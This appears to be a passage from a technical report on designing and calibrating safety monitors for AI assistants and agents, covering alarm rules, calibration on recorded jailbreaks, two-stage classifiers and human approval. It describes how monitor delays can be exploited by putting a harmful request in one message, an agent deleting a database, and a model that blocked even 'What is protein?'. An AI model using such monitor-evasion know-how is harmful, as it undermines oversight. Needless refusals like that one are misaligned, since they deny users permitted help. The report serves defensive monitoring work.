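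The result holds even if the harm lasts only one turn, as when an agent runs one destructive command and goes back to ordinary work, but CUSUM is then no longer optimal. *Quickest Search for a Change Point* (Heydari and Tajer, 2018) extends the result to streams with several short episodes of harm. Moustakides also covers a monitor that watches for two kinds of harm, such as deletions and leaks. The best rule then usually applies a threshold to a weighted average of the two likelihood ratios, with weights that make the monitor equally likely to catch either kind.

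In real conversations, the turns before the harm often do contain evidence. PocketOS's agent searched for an access token before it deleted anything. A monitor can use such evidence and still follow the Shewhart rule if its score for each turn accounts for the whole conversation.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that used the safety classifier Llama Guard to score the conversation so far after each turn. The monitor raised an alarm if that score alone crossed a fixed threshold. In conversations where testers had tried to get harmful replies from a model, a more complex test that combined scores over time caught more of the harmful cases. But the fixed threshold raised alarms earlier, which matters more when only the next turn or two count.

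### A second turn makes the previous score useful

With a two-turn window, harm that began one turn ago may still be worth stopping. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017), a paper on satellite navigation, noted that the best rule for windows longer than one observation was still unknown. In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026), Tajer and Heydari found the rule with the highest chance of success, averaged over the turns on which harm could begin. They do not claim that it is also the best in the worst case.

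For two turns, the rule uses the statistic

l(t) × (1 + l(t−1)),

where l(t) is the likelihood ratio of the current score and l(t−1) that of the previous one. Multiplied out, this is l(t) + l(t)l(t−1). The first term is the evidence that harm began on this turn, and the second is the evidence that it began on the turn before. The rule ignores older scores, because an alarm about harm that began earlier would come too late.

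In the example, a score x has a likelihood ratio of e^(x − 0.5). Two consecutive scores of 1.6 each have a ratio of 3.0, so the statistic is 3.0 × (1 + 3.0), or 12. A score of −1 followed by 2.8 also gives 12. Two moderately high scores can therefore count as much as one very high score, although the Shewhart rule would trigger only on the 2.8.

The boundary for this statistic also depends on recent evidence, because the current likelihood ratio becomes part of the next turn's statistic if the monitor waits. A high score therefore strengthens the case for an alarm and also makes waiting another turn more valuable. The monitor intervenes when the statistic equals or exceeds the value of continuing, which the operator computes in advance. For two turns, this rule reduces to a threshold on the current score that falls as the previous score rises.

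A fixed boundary is simpler than the exact one and often nearly as good. In an example from Tajer and Heydari with a three-turn window and about one false alarm per 100 turns, the exact boundary caught 73.4% of cases and the fixed one caught 68.7%. The exact boundary is also hard to compute for windows longer than two or three turns.

In the N(0,1) to N(1,1) example, the optimal two-turn rule catches slightly more harm within two turns than the Shewhart rule. At about one false alarm per 100 turns, it catches 19.2%, compared with 17.6% for Shewhart and 9.9% for CUSUM. These are the lowest figures among the five starting turns that Tajer and Heydari tried. At one false alarm per 20 turns, the three rules are almost equal, with the optimal rule catching 45.5%, Shewhart 45.2% and CUSUM 43.2%.

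CUSUM does badly because it usually needs several turns to build up its total. Starting from zero with a threshold of 2.85, it raises an alarm on the first harmful turn only if the score is at least 3.35, which happens about 1% of the time. From the same starting point, it matches the Shewhart rule when the window is about three turns long and outperforms it at four.

The comparison is slightly unfair to CUSUM, because rules with the same average run length can raise their false alarms at different times. In the first two turns of a harmless conversation, the Shewhart rule raises a false alarm 2% of the time and CUSUM only about 0.4%. Sokolov and colleagues warn that a long average run length does not limit the false-alarm rate in any particular stretch of turns. If every conversation lasted two turns and any harm was present from the start, the best test would add the two scores. With false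 alarms in 2% of harmless conversations, it would catch 26% of harmful ones, but never before the second turn.

The two-turn rule has a larger advantage when no single score can be strong evidence. In another of Tajer and Heydari's examples, the likelihood ratio of one observation never exceeds 5, so two turns can add at most 2 × log 5, about 3.2, to a CUSUM total that starts at zero. If the threshold is above 3.2, CUSUM can't catch such harm in time. A monitor that only labels turns "low", "medium" or "high" could have the same problem.

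### Waiting for a second flag

A simpler way to use two turns is the patient rule from the first section, which intervenes only after two flags in a row.

To compare the two-flag rule fairly with the Shewhart rule, the operator should lower its threshold until both rules have the same average run length. If a harmless turn raises a flag with probability a, two flags in a row take (1 + a)/a² turns on average. That average is 100 when a is 10.5%, so the threshold falls from 2.33 to 1.25. A harmful turn then raises a flag 40% of the time.

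An alarm on the first harmful turn requires a flag on the harmless turn before it, which is there by chance about 9.6% of the time. The probability is therefore 0.096 × 0.40, or about 4%. Otherwise both harmful turns have to raise flags, which adds 0.904 × 0.40², or about 14%. The table also shows a stronger score, for which harmful turns follow N(3,1):

| Rule, at one false alarm per 100 turns | Weak score, one turn | Weak score, two turns | Strong score, one turn | Strong score, two turns |
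|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart rule | 9% | 17.6% | 75% | 94% |
| Two flags in a row | 4% | 18% | 9% | 92% |

Waiting for confirmation works about as well as acting at once when the window is two turns. If the window is only one turn, waiting loses more than half of the catches when the score is weak and nearly nine in ten when it is strong. When harm begins on the first turn of a conversation, no earlier flag can help, and the weak-score figures fall to 0% and 16%.

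If an operator delays every Shewhart alarm by one turn without lowering the threshold, the share caught within a two-turn window falls from 17.6% to 9%, because only alarms from the first harmful turn still arrive in time.

The table also shows that a better score helps far more than an extra turn. With the weak score, a second turn raises the Shewhart rule's chance from 9% to 17.6%. The stronger score raises it to 75% on the first turn, a level the rule would need about 14 turns to reach with the weak score.

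Waiting for two flags in a row looks better than acting on one when there is no deadline. Antzoulakos and Rakitzis (2010), in *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications*, compared the average delays of charts that react to both high and low values, with each set to one false alarm per 370 observations. For a shift of 1, the two-in-a-row rule took 25.8 observations and the Shewhart rule, which acts on a single flag, took 43.9. For a shift of 3, the Shewhart rule was faster, taking 2.00 observations while the two-in-a-row rule took 2.39. An operator who reads only the first comparison could choose the wrong rule for a harm that allows one turn.

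### When flags repeat

All of these figures assume independent scores, and the two-flags rule depends on that assumption more than the Shewhart rule does. Suppose harmless turns still raise flags 10.5% of the time, but half of those flags repeat on the next turn, as they might with the toxicologist. The average wait for a first false alarm under the two-flags rule then falls from 100 turns to 36. Under a Shewhart rule that flags 1% of turns, the same rate of repetition increases the average wait from 100 turns to about 200, because the flags come in clusters.

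The two-flags rule would need a threshold of about 1.76, up from 1.25, to get back to one false alarm per 100 turns. If scores on harmful turns were still independent, it would then catch only about 6% of harm within two turns, down from 18%. It would catch more if flags on harmful turns also tended to repeat.

*A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) shows the problem in a factory's temperature readings. If the readings were independent, the chance of two consecutive false alarms would be about 7.3 in a million, or roughly one pair in six months of continuous production. Yet pairs of readings outside the limits appeared in charts covering only two days. The paper concludes that standard charts would stop production far too often.

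Turns in a conversation are also correlated. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that safety classifier scores can inherit this correlation, so many turns may contain much less information than their number suggests. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behavior by AI models, found that when a model's first reply broke a requirement, its second reply broke the same one in 69% of cases, compared with 26% after a clean first reply. These are repeated violations rather than repeated false alarms, and part of the pattern may come from the AI judge, since the same one labeled every turn. But a monitor that misjudges one turn may well misjudge the next for the same reason.

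### How many turns the evidence needs

Tajer and Heydari's work also gives a quick way to tell whether a window is long enough for weak scores to add up. They compare it with this number of turns, which they call the information scale:

log(average run length) / average evidence per harmful turn.

For the weak score, the average evidence is 0.5 per turn. At one false alarm per 100 turns, the scale is ln(100)/0.5, or about 9 turns. It falls to 6 turns at one false alarm per 20 turns and rises to 14 at one per 1,000. For the strong score, the average evidence is 4.5 per turn and the scale is about one turn, which is why the Shewhart rule does well on the first turn.

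Tajer and Heydari prove that if the window exceeds this scale by a fixed proportion, the chance of catching harm in time approaches 1 as the required run length grows. In their simulations with shorter windows, the chance falls. The scale is not a sharp cutoff at practical run lengths, and a window of exactly 9 turns would still miss many cases.

Some monitoring tasks allow much more time than a turn or two. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies drift in long conversations, counts an alarm as a detection if it comes within 33 turns of the change. Its main monitor averages the latest 20 available scores, which is reasonable for a 33-turn window but useless when the harm is complete in two turns.

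### When the window is far too short

If the scale is 9 turns and the window is one or two, no way of combining scores will make the monitor accurate enough. The operator can improve the score, accept more false alarms, or stop relying on the score for that action.

The following table shows how the first two choices trade off. It gives the average run length if the Shewhart rule has to catch a certain share of harm on the first turn, where the shift is the distance between the average harmful and harmless scores in standard deviations:

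| Shift | To catch 50% | To catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 turns | 1.6 turns |
| 2 | 44 turns | 4 turns |
| 3 | 740 turns | 23 turns |
| 4 | 32,000 turns | 300 turns |

Catching 90% of harm means interrupting 61% of harmless turns with a shift of 1 and one in 300 with a shift of 4.

A better classifier can increase the shift. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored step-by-step solutions to math problems, a separate checking model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions at a false-alarm rate near 30%, while the solving model's own confidence caught about 50%. Holding the action to collect more evidence can also increase the shift. Averaging nine independent checks with a shift of 1 each would be as good as one check with a shift of 3. But classifiers that read the same text will share many mistakes, so looking up what a command would delete is likely to add more than running another classifier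 on that text.

A monitor can also gather more evidence within a single turn by scoring every token of a long reply. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a CUSUM with learned scores to detect when a model starts making a false claim. In the cases it caught, the CUSUM needed 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler token-by-token method with the same false-alarm rate. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens. Accumulating evidence can therefore work within one turn, provided the service holds the text back until the check is done.

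Whether more false alarms are acceptable depends on how bad they are compared with the harm the monitor prevents. Suppose harm begins once in 1,000 turns, is complete in one turn, and is 100 times as bad as a false intervention. Intervening is then worthwhile when the likelihood ratio is above about 10. With the weak score, the monitor catches only 3.6% of harm at this threshold. Per 1,000 turns, it prevents harm equivalent to 3.6 false interventions but makes 2.5 false interventions, so it is hardly better than no monitor. With the strong score, it prevents harm equivalent to 77 false interventions and makes 12.

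For a harm with a loss of 10,000, the weak-score monitor would have to interrupt 96% of harmless turns. A confirmation rule for one class of action is much more selective, as it is for the other very large harms. If one harmless turn in 200 includes a proposed permanent deletion, requiring confirmation for every such deletion interrupts one harmless turn in 200 and holds every harmful deletion that the system recognizes as permanent. At the same average run length, the Shewhart rule with the weak score would stop fewer than 6% of those harmful deletions.

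## Calibrating the threshold on recorded conversations

The rules in the last two sections require the distributions of harmful and harmless scores, which an operator rarely knows. An operator with labeled recordings can instead choose the threshold that would have worked on those conversations.

### Limiting missed attacks with Conf-Guard

Conf-Guard, the monitor that Zhang and colleagues built against multi-turn jailbreaks, limits the share of attacks that succeed. In its own notation a low score means harm. With the scores turned round, so that a high one means harm, the method works like this:

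1. Collect harmful conversations and label each with its last safe stopping turn. If the first harmful reply comes at turn 5, the label is 4.
2. Score every turn, including the reply.
3. For each possible threshold, count the conversations in which a score reaches it by the first harmful reply. The monitor would have blocked that reply, so these conversations stop in time.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which enough conversations stop in time.

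To stop a share γ of future attacks, the monitor must stop a slightly larger share of the n recorded attacks in time, at least γ(n + 1)/n. For a target of 90% and 100 recorded attacks, it must stop at least 91 in time.

If a new attack comes from the same source as the recorded ones, the chosen threshold gives the monitor at least a 90% chance of stopping it before its first harmful reply. Every attack has a highest threshold that would still catch it. When the attacks are ranked by this value, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 101 places. The chosen threshold catches attacks in 91 of those places, and 91/101 is just over 90%.

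This argument assumes that the conversations are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way, so the guarantee holds even with the correlated scores that undermine the proofs for CUSUM. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet the assumption by choosing red teams (people hired to attack the model) at random from a pool. They use "delay" to mean a hold, so none of their labels covers a one-turn wait.

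The guarantee does not protect harmless users from being blocked, since a monitor that blocks everyone satisfies it. The number of harmless conversations the monitor stops depends on the score. Conf-Guard's best scores usually combine a safety classifier's output with the reply's average distance from the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless turns, which measures how unusual the reply is.

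The table shows the version built on the classifier WildGuard, with the threshold set to stop 5% of harmless conversations. In all three tests, the researchers had told the target model to comply with harmful requests on the last turn:

| Attacks | Share the monitor guarantees to stop | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, against GPT-5 | 97% | 3.4% |
| Automated, against Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 12.5% |
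| Written by human red-teamers | 44.5% | 47.2% |

An operator who can tolerate only 5% false refusals would therefore get a weak guarantee against the human attacks. The test on human attacks includes only 89 of them, so the 47.2% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Its harmless conversations also come from real users, who may be harder to tell from attackers than simulated users are.

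### What one more turn buys

A simple extension of Zhang and colleagues' method can estimate the value of a one-turn delay, which they do not test. If a harm allows a wait, stopping one turn after the first harmful reply still counts as in time. The operator moves each label one turn later, recalibrates, and measures how much false refusals fall. This extension is untested, and all the numbers below are invented.

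Suppose an operator has ten recorded attacks:

| Attack | First harmful reply | Highest score by then | Score one turn later | Highest score including that turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn 3 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Turn 4 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Turn 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 4 | Turn 6 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | Turn 3 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 6 | Turn 5 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
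| 7 | Turn 4 | 0.58 | Conversation over | 0.58 |
| 8 | Turn 7 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 9 | Turn 3 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 10 | Turn 5 | 0.73 | Conversation over | 0.73 |

To stop 80% of attacks, the monitor has to stop at least 0.8 × 11/10 = 88% of the recorded ones in time, which means nine of the ten. With the original labels, the highest threshold that does this is 0.42. With the extra turn, it is 0.66. A conversation that scores between 0.42 and 0.66 used to trigger an intervention and now gets another turn.

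Suppose that 7 of 20 harmless conversations reach 0.42 at some point, but only 2 reach 0.66. False refusals then fall from 35% to 10%, and those 25 percentage points are what the delay buys. The price is that the first harmful reply gets out in four attacks instead of one. If p is the share of conversations that are attacks, F the cost of a false refusal and D the harm done by that reply, the delay is worthwhile when

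0.3pD < 0.25(1 − p)F.

If one conversation in 100 is an attack, the monitor can wait a turn only if D is below about 80 false refusals. It therefore can't wait when the folder is irreplaceable, because D was 100, but it can when the folder is recoverable, because D is well below that limit.

Attacks 7 and 10 both end with the harmful reply, so moving their labels one turn later would make "never intervene" count as stopping in time. The threshold would then rise to 0.74, and neither attack would trigger an alarm. The operator should leave the label where it is when a recording ends with the harmful reply. Many recordings may have this problem, including TurnGate's harmful dialogues, which all end at closure, and the operator can't learn from them what another turn would have revealed.

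Ten attacks are also too few to rely on. The 80% guarantee is an average over all the samples of ten that the operator might have collected. Even if the attacks are independent, the threshold from a particular sample has about a 15% chance of stopping fewer than 70% of future attacks. With 416 attacks, as in Zhang and colleagues' larger tests, the share of future attacks stopped would usually be within 4 percentage points of the target.

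### Limiting false alarms with a bet

For a mild harm, an operator may care more about limiting false alarms. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents. Another model scores each step of an agent's run, and the monitor uses the scores to decide whether the run is going to fail. With a limit of 5%, at most 5% of successful runs should ever trigger an alarm, however long they last. Setting an average run length before a false alarm doesn't guarantee this.

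The test resembles a bet against the claim that the run will succeed. The bettor starts with a stake of 1, and after each step the stake equals the likelihood ratio of all the scores so far. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, so the stake does not grow on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

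In the first section's example, 80% of harmful turns and 1% of harmless turns crossed the threshold. A crossing multiplies the stake by 80, and a turn without one multiplies it by about 0.2. A crossing on turn 1 therefore raises an alarm immediately. If the first crossing comes on turn 2, the stake reaches only 16, which is too low for an alarm, so the monitor keeps watching. Each turn without a crossing makes a later false alarm less likely, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. Acting on any single crossing gave a 40% chance over 50 turns.

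Like Wald's test, this bet is slow to detect harm that begins late. Sadhuka and colleagues partly avoid this delay by using past runs, which can include runs that went wrong late, to learn the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence of scores.

Because a learned ratio is only approximate, Ville's limit may not hold. When Schirmer and colleagues used the 1/α threshold with learned ratios, the false alarm rate exceeded limits of 5% and 10% in one of their tests. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold too. They record the highest stake in each successful run and choose a threshold so that, with high confidence, no more than the permitted share of such runs would exceed it.

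With false alarms limited to 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several sources, E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. A threshold calibrated on the latest score alone caught 36% of failing runs and stopped 12% of successful ones. On math problems with a limit of 30%, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. Most safety monitors would need much stricter limits than these.

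### Is the betting test worth the trouble?

Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the same collection of math problems and found the opposite order. The single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while E-valuator flagged more of them but much later.

The two comparisons used different models to solve and score the problems. Schirmer and colleagues also average the delay only over the wrong solutions that each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end will look slower by this measure, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones. Still, their result fits the earlier finding that combining scores adds little when a single score is strong.

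Their single threshold is also more flexible, because the operator can use it to limit missed harm instead of false alarms, as Conf-Guard does. Sadhuka and colleagues say that E-valuator could do this too if the two hypotheses were swapped, but they do not test it.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses betting with rules that a person can read. A language model proposed observable signs of trouble, such as tool errors and repeated actions, and a search combined them into seven rules. At each step, the stake grows if any rule applies and shrinks otherwise. The method learns and calibrates on the same runs, which helps when labeled runs are scarce. Because it reuses the runs, its guarantee also requires that swapping a few training runs would not change the monitor's behavior much.

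Chen and colleagues tested it on a small coding model fixing software bugs. It stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, and saved 34% of the tokens. With only 22 successful runs, the actual rate of false alarms could be from about 3% to 35%.

This monitor also intervenes late. Chen and colleagues do not let it intervene before step 50, and in practice their settings make it wait longer. The alarm requires a stake of 100, and a step on which a rule applies multiplies the stake by only 1.066, so the alarm could not come before step 73 even if a rule applied at every step. That delay may be acceptable for saving computing time on a run of up to 500 steps, but PocketOS's agent deleted the database in three steps.

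| Monitor | Task | Failures caught | False alarms | When it stops a failing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | Questions needing several sources | 78% | 31% | After 5.5 steps on average, in the math test |
| Single calibrated threshold | Math problems | Over 90% | Limit of 30% | About halfway through |
| Learn then Bet | Software bugs | 30% | 14% | Step 73 at the earliest |

The tasks differ too much for a reader to rank the monitors from the table. In all of these tests, a late alarm wastes computation or leaves a wrong answer uncorrected. The guarantees limit how often false alarms occur but don't cover how quickly a correct alarm comes, so an operator has to measure timing separately.

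### Charging for lateness

The eRisk penalty described earlier is part of a measure called early risk detection error (ERDE). The penalty rises steeply around round 50, so a system has time to wait for confirmation. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* uses a gate, set to three, that requires sustained confidence before an alert. Its best runs scored 0.73 on F1 and 0.70 on a version of F1 that also penalizes late alerts.

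An operator could replace the 50 with the length of the detection window, but the formula works poorly for short windows. With a two-turn window, an alarm on the first turn would receive 27% of the penalty for a miss, and an alarm on turn 3, when the harm is complete, would receive only 73%. A sharp cutoff like TurnGate's, which gives no credit after closure, suits harms with short windows better.

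ERDE also counts delay from the first message, even when the harm begins later. If an assistant behaves well for 200 turns and then starts encouraging a delusion, an immediate alarm on turn 201 would score as badly as a miss. Counting from the first message makes sense in eRisk, where the task is to recognize a person's condition from as few messages as possible. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) describes a system for another eRisk task, in which an AI interviews simulated people and estimates how depressed they are. The organizers reduce some of the scores as the interview gets longer, and the paper suggests stopping sooner once the system is confident about the symptoms. A monitor that watches for harm starting partway through a conversation also needs labels for the turn where the harm starts.

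Schirmer and colleagues measure delay as a share of the whole sequence. An alarm halfway through comes at turn 2 of a four-turn conversation but at turn 50 of a 100-turn one, so this measure can't be used to tell whether an alarm came within a fixed detection window.

### When a warning reverses

The closest research on how often suspicion fades is about derailment, when an online discussion between people turns into personal attacks. *Trouble on the Horizon* (2019) introduced a model that updates its forecast after every comment. The paper also noted a limitation of its labels, which record whether a conversation derailed but not whether it later got back on track.

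*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) measures how well a model revises its warnings. Its recovery score is the share of conversations in which the model correctly withdraws a warning, minus the share in which it withdraws a warning that was right. An operator can count the same two outcomes after a one-turn wait, but should not weigh them equally. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, waiting clears 60 false warnings and two correct ones. The recovery score is positive, at 5.8%. But if each missed harm is as bad as 100 false alarms, waiting makes things worse, because it adds the equivalent of 200 false alarms and prevents only 60.

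*Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) describes a system that simulates how a discussion might continue and defers its warning if the simulations include a plausible path to recovery. This substantially reduced false positives without making the forecasts less accurate. SafeDream also simulates future turns, but to raise an alarm sooner.

Deferring a warning works for arguments because a moderator can still step in after the next comment. But after an agent leaks a password, the conversation can return to normal, and the score would then fall even though the harm had already happened.

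### How calibration fails

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that limiting false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent cases labeled harmless. A limit of 10% takes 29. In one of Gao's tests, on an agent using customer-management software, only 23 such cases were available, so no threshold qualified and the monitor never raised an alarm. A dashboard would show zero false alarms, which could easily be mistaken for good performance.

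The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one case. Even with enough cases, the monitor may catch little or no harm at the chosen threshold. One of Gao's monitors ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time, but at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Operators should check how much harm a monitor catches at the threshold they will use.

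A threshold can become unsuitable when the users or models change. In one test, Gao set the threshold to keep false alarms below 10%, but the monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the chance of a rate this high would have been less than 0.2%. Operators can check for this problem by regularly reviewing a random sample of conversations and comparing the false-alarm rate with the limit.

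The false-alarm rate can be low overall but high in one group. A text-based monitor in Gao's study flagged only 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. The Slack figure represents only two cases out of 14, but breaking down a larger sample this way could reveal a group of users who get most of the false alarms.

New attacks can weaken a guarantee against missed harm in the same way. Zhang and colleagues calibrated Conf-Guard on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others. The guarantee usually held but failed with some classifiers. The operator should also recalibrate after each update to the assistant, because an update changes the assistant's replies and therefore the scores.

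An operator who calibrates on long test conversations will overestimate the benefit of waiting a turn if real users leave after one exchange. In the invented example, if attacks 3 and 5 had also ended with the harmful reply, the recalibrated threshold would have stayed at 0.42 and the delay would have had no benefit. The warning sign is a large share of flagged conversations with no next turn.

The monitor's own interventions create a similar gap, because once it stops a conversation, nobody learns whether the next turn would have cleared the user. If the operator later recalibrates only on conversations that ran to the end, the sample will lack most of the suspicious ones.

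Someone who knows about the delay can put the whole harmful request into one message and get the reply before the monitor intervenes. Recordings from before the delay contain few such conversations, so they no longer represent the attacks the monitor will face. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a general version of this problem. Passing a fixed check does not limit what someone does after learning that the checking has ended, whereas continued monitoring can.

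This behavior would show up as a growing number of conversations that end on their first flagged turn, especially if many come from the same account. Letting the monitor wait only once per account, instead of once per conversation, would block its easiest form, though people can open new accounts.

The operator can also make the delay unpredictable. If the monitor acts at once on a random fifth of first flags, a person who tries to exploit the delay five times has about a 67% chance of triggering at least one immediate intervention. The monitor would also intervene against some harmless users whom the next turn would have cleared. The operator could still use the flags on which the monitor waits to measure how often the next turn clears a suspicion, and because those flags are chosen at random, they would be a fair sample for the next calibration.

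## What to do during the turn of waiting

So far, this report has mostly considered two options for the monitor, intervening and letting the turn through. Several other steps are milder than intervening, and some of them prevent the release of anything harmful while the monitor waits for more evidence. The steps below are ordered roughly by how much they disrupt a harmless user.

### A second check while the reply is held

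OpenAI and Anthropic both use two-stage monitoring, in which only what a lightweight check flags goes on to a check that needs more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 object detector, in which a lightweight layer quickly rejected most of the negative examples.

In the system Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe first reads the internal activity Claude already produces as it writes. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long background test, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, or about 110 requests for each one the system refused.

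The paper compares four designs:

| Design | Computing cost | Serious holes per million attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and reply | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The second stage mainly saves computation. Refusals fell by only about a third from the first design to the last. The 0.38% given earlier for the predecessor comes from a 2025 test of the original system. The last design's figure for vulnerabilities is based on just one, found in 198,000 attempts. Anthropic reports that the extra computation is about 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

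The probe also makes different mistakes from a classifier that reads the text, so averaging their scores works better than using either alone.

A second check can also overrule a correct flag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks an agent's commands before they run. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags a command, the same model reasons about it at length in a second stage. The second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% of harmless commands to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous commands that got through from 6.6% to 17% (about 9 of 52 real cases).

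Let p be the share of commands that are dangerous, L the loss when one gets through and F the cost of a false block. The second stage is worth having if

0.104pL < 0.081(1 − p)F.

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, L has to be below about 780 false blocks. For a command that could destroy a production database, acting on the first stage's flag may be better.

### Stopping a reply midway

A streaming monitor scores a reply while the model is still writing it, so it can also wait for more evidence within a single reply. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word is not enough to flag a whole reply. Li and colleagues' monitor stops a reply once it has flagged k tokens as harmful, and the operator chooses k. A larger k means fewer false stops but more missed harmful replies.

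A buffer can keep harmful text from reaching the user before the monitor stops the reply. If the monitor usually needs 50 tokens to reach the count it requires and the service always holds back the latest 50, most harmful passages never reach the screen. At 50 tokens a second, the user would see the reply start one second late.

When a classifier stops a reply from Claude, software using the model receives the partial text and a code marking the refusal, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The developer must then remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, because Claude will otherwise keep refusing. The refusal arrives as a successful response, so an operator who tracks only error rates will not see false stops.

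### A weaker answer

A service can give an answer that would be less useful to an attacker, rather than refuse. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, does this by handing flagged requests to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one false alarm can affect many later turns.

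As with the steps for a suicidal user, a milder response justifies a lower threshold, but the reduction is smaller if the response also prevents less harm. If a weaker answer is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal but prevents only half as much harm, the monitor can act at a fifth of the odds that a refusal would require.

Developers can use such a step too freely. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and that even "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these switches by about 85%.

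### A question that separates the cases

A question helps only if harmful and harmless users tend to answer it differently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the employee who wants the contractor's folder deleted is destroying evidence. Almost anyone can give a plausible answer to "What is this for?", so the answer barely changes that probability. A ticket number that the system can look up is better evidence. If 90% of honest administrators have a valid one and only 10% of people destroying evidence do, a valid number lowers the probability to about 5% and a missing one raises it to about 79%.

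TrajSafe, the monitor from *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, can ask such questions through the assistant. It is a small, 3-billion-parameter model that reads the conversation after each user message and can add an instruction for the assistant's next reply, though it usually adds nothing. Besides the reminders, questions and refusals mentioned earlier, it can have the assistant leave out specifics or move toward a safer goal.

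In training, TrajSafe tried two alternative instructions at each turn and continued the conversation with each to see how it ended. Half of its reward was for a harmless outcome and half for restraint. It got full credit for restraint in a harmful conversation if it intervened once or twice, and in a harmless one only if it never intervened.

The tests used 132 harmful and 146 harmless scenarios with simulated users:

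| Assistant | Harmful conversations, without and with TrajSafe | Needless refusals, without and with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% → 10% | 8.9% → 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% → 0.8% | 21.2% → 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14% → 0.8% | 12.3% → 15.1% |

With Llama, the best ordinary safety classifier left 30% of the harmful conversations harmful and raised needless refusals to 55%. But the classifiers in this comparison could only warn the assistant, which could ignore the warning. A service that blocks every flagged turn might prevent more harm with the same classifier.

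In one example, a parent wants to put hidden spyware on a teenager's phone and alternates between asking for help with covert monitoring and asking ordinary questions about parental controls. TrajSafe intervened on the two turns about covert monitoring and let the other three pass.

TrajSafe had little effect on general ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.7% to 68.3%. The losses were mostly in law and medicine, where TrajSafe sometimes treated an exam question as a real patient's case and had the assistant recommend a specialist. Counting refusals also misses answers that became vaguer but weren't refusals. TrajSafe added 3.3 seconds to a 9.6-second turn. Real attackers who know how it works may do better than the simulated ones.

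### Blocking one tool call, or asking a person

An agent can often continue without the action that looks dangerous. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks a command, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer way. A false block therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the whole task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

How much safety a monitor gains by asking a person depends on how carefully the person reviews the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5%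 of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. Still, Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests. They reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that people review one larger decision more carefully than many small ones. A monitor should therefore involve a person rarely and provide enough context for an informed decision.

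### Short delays in hospital alarms
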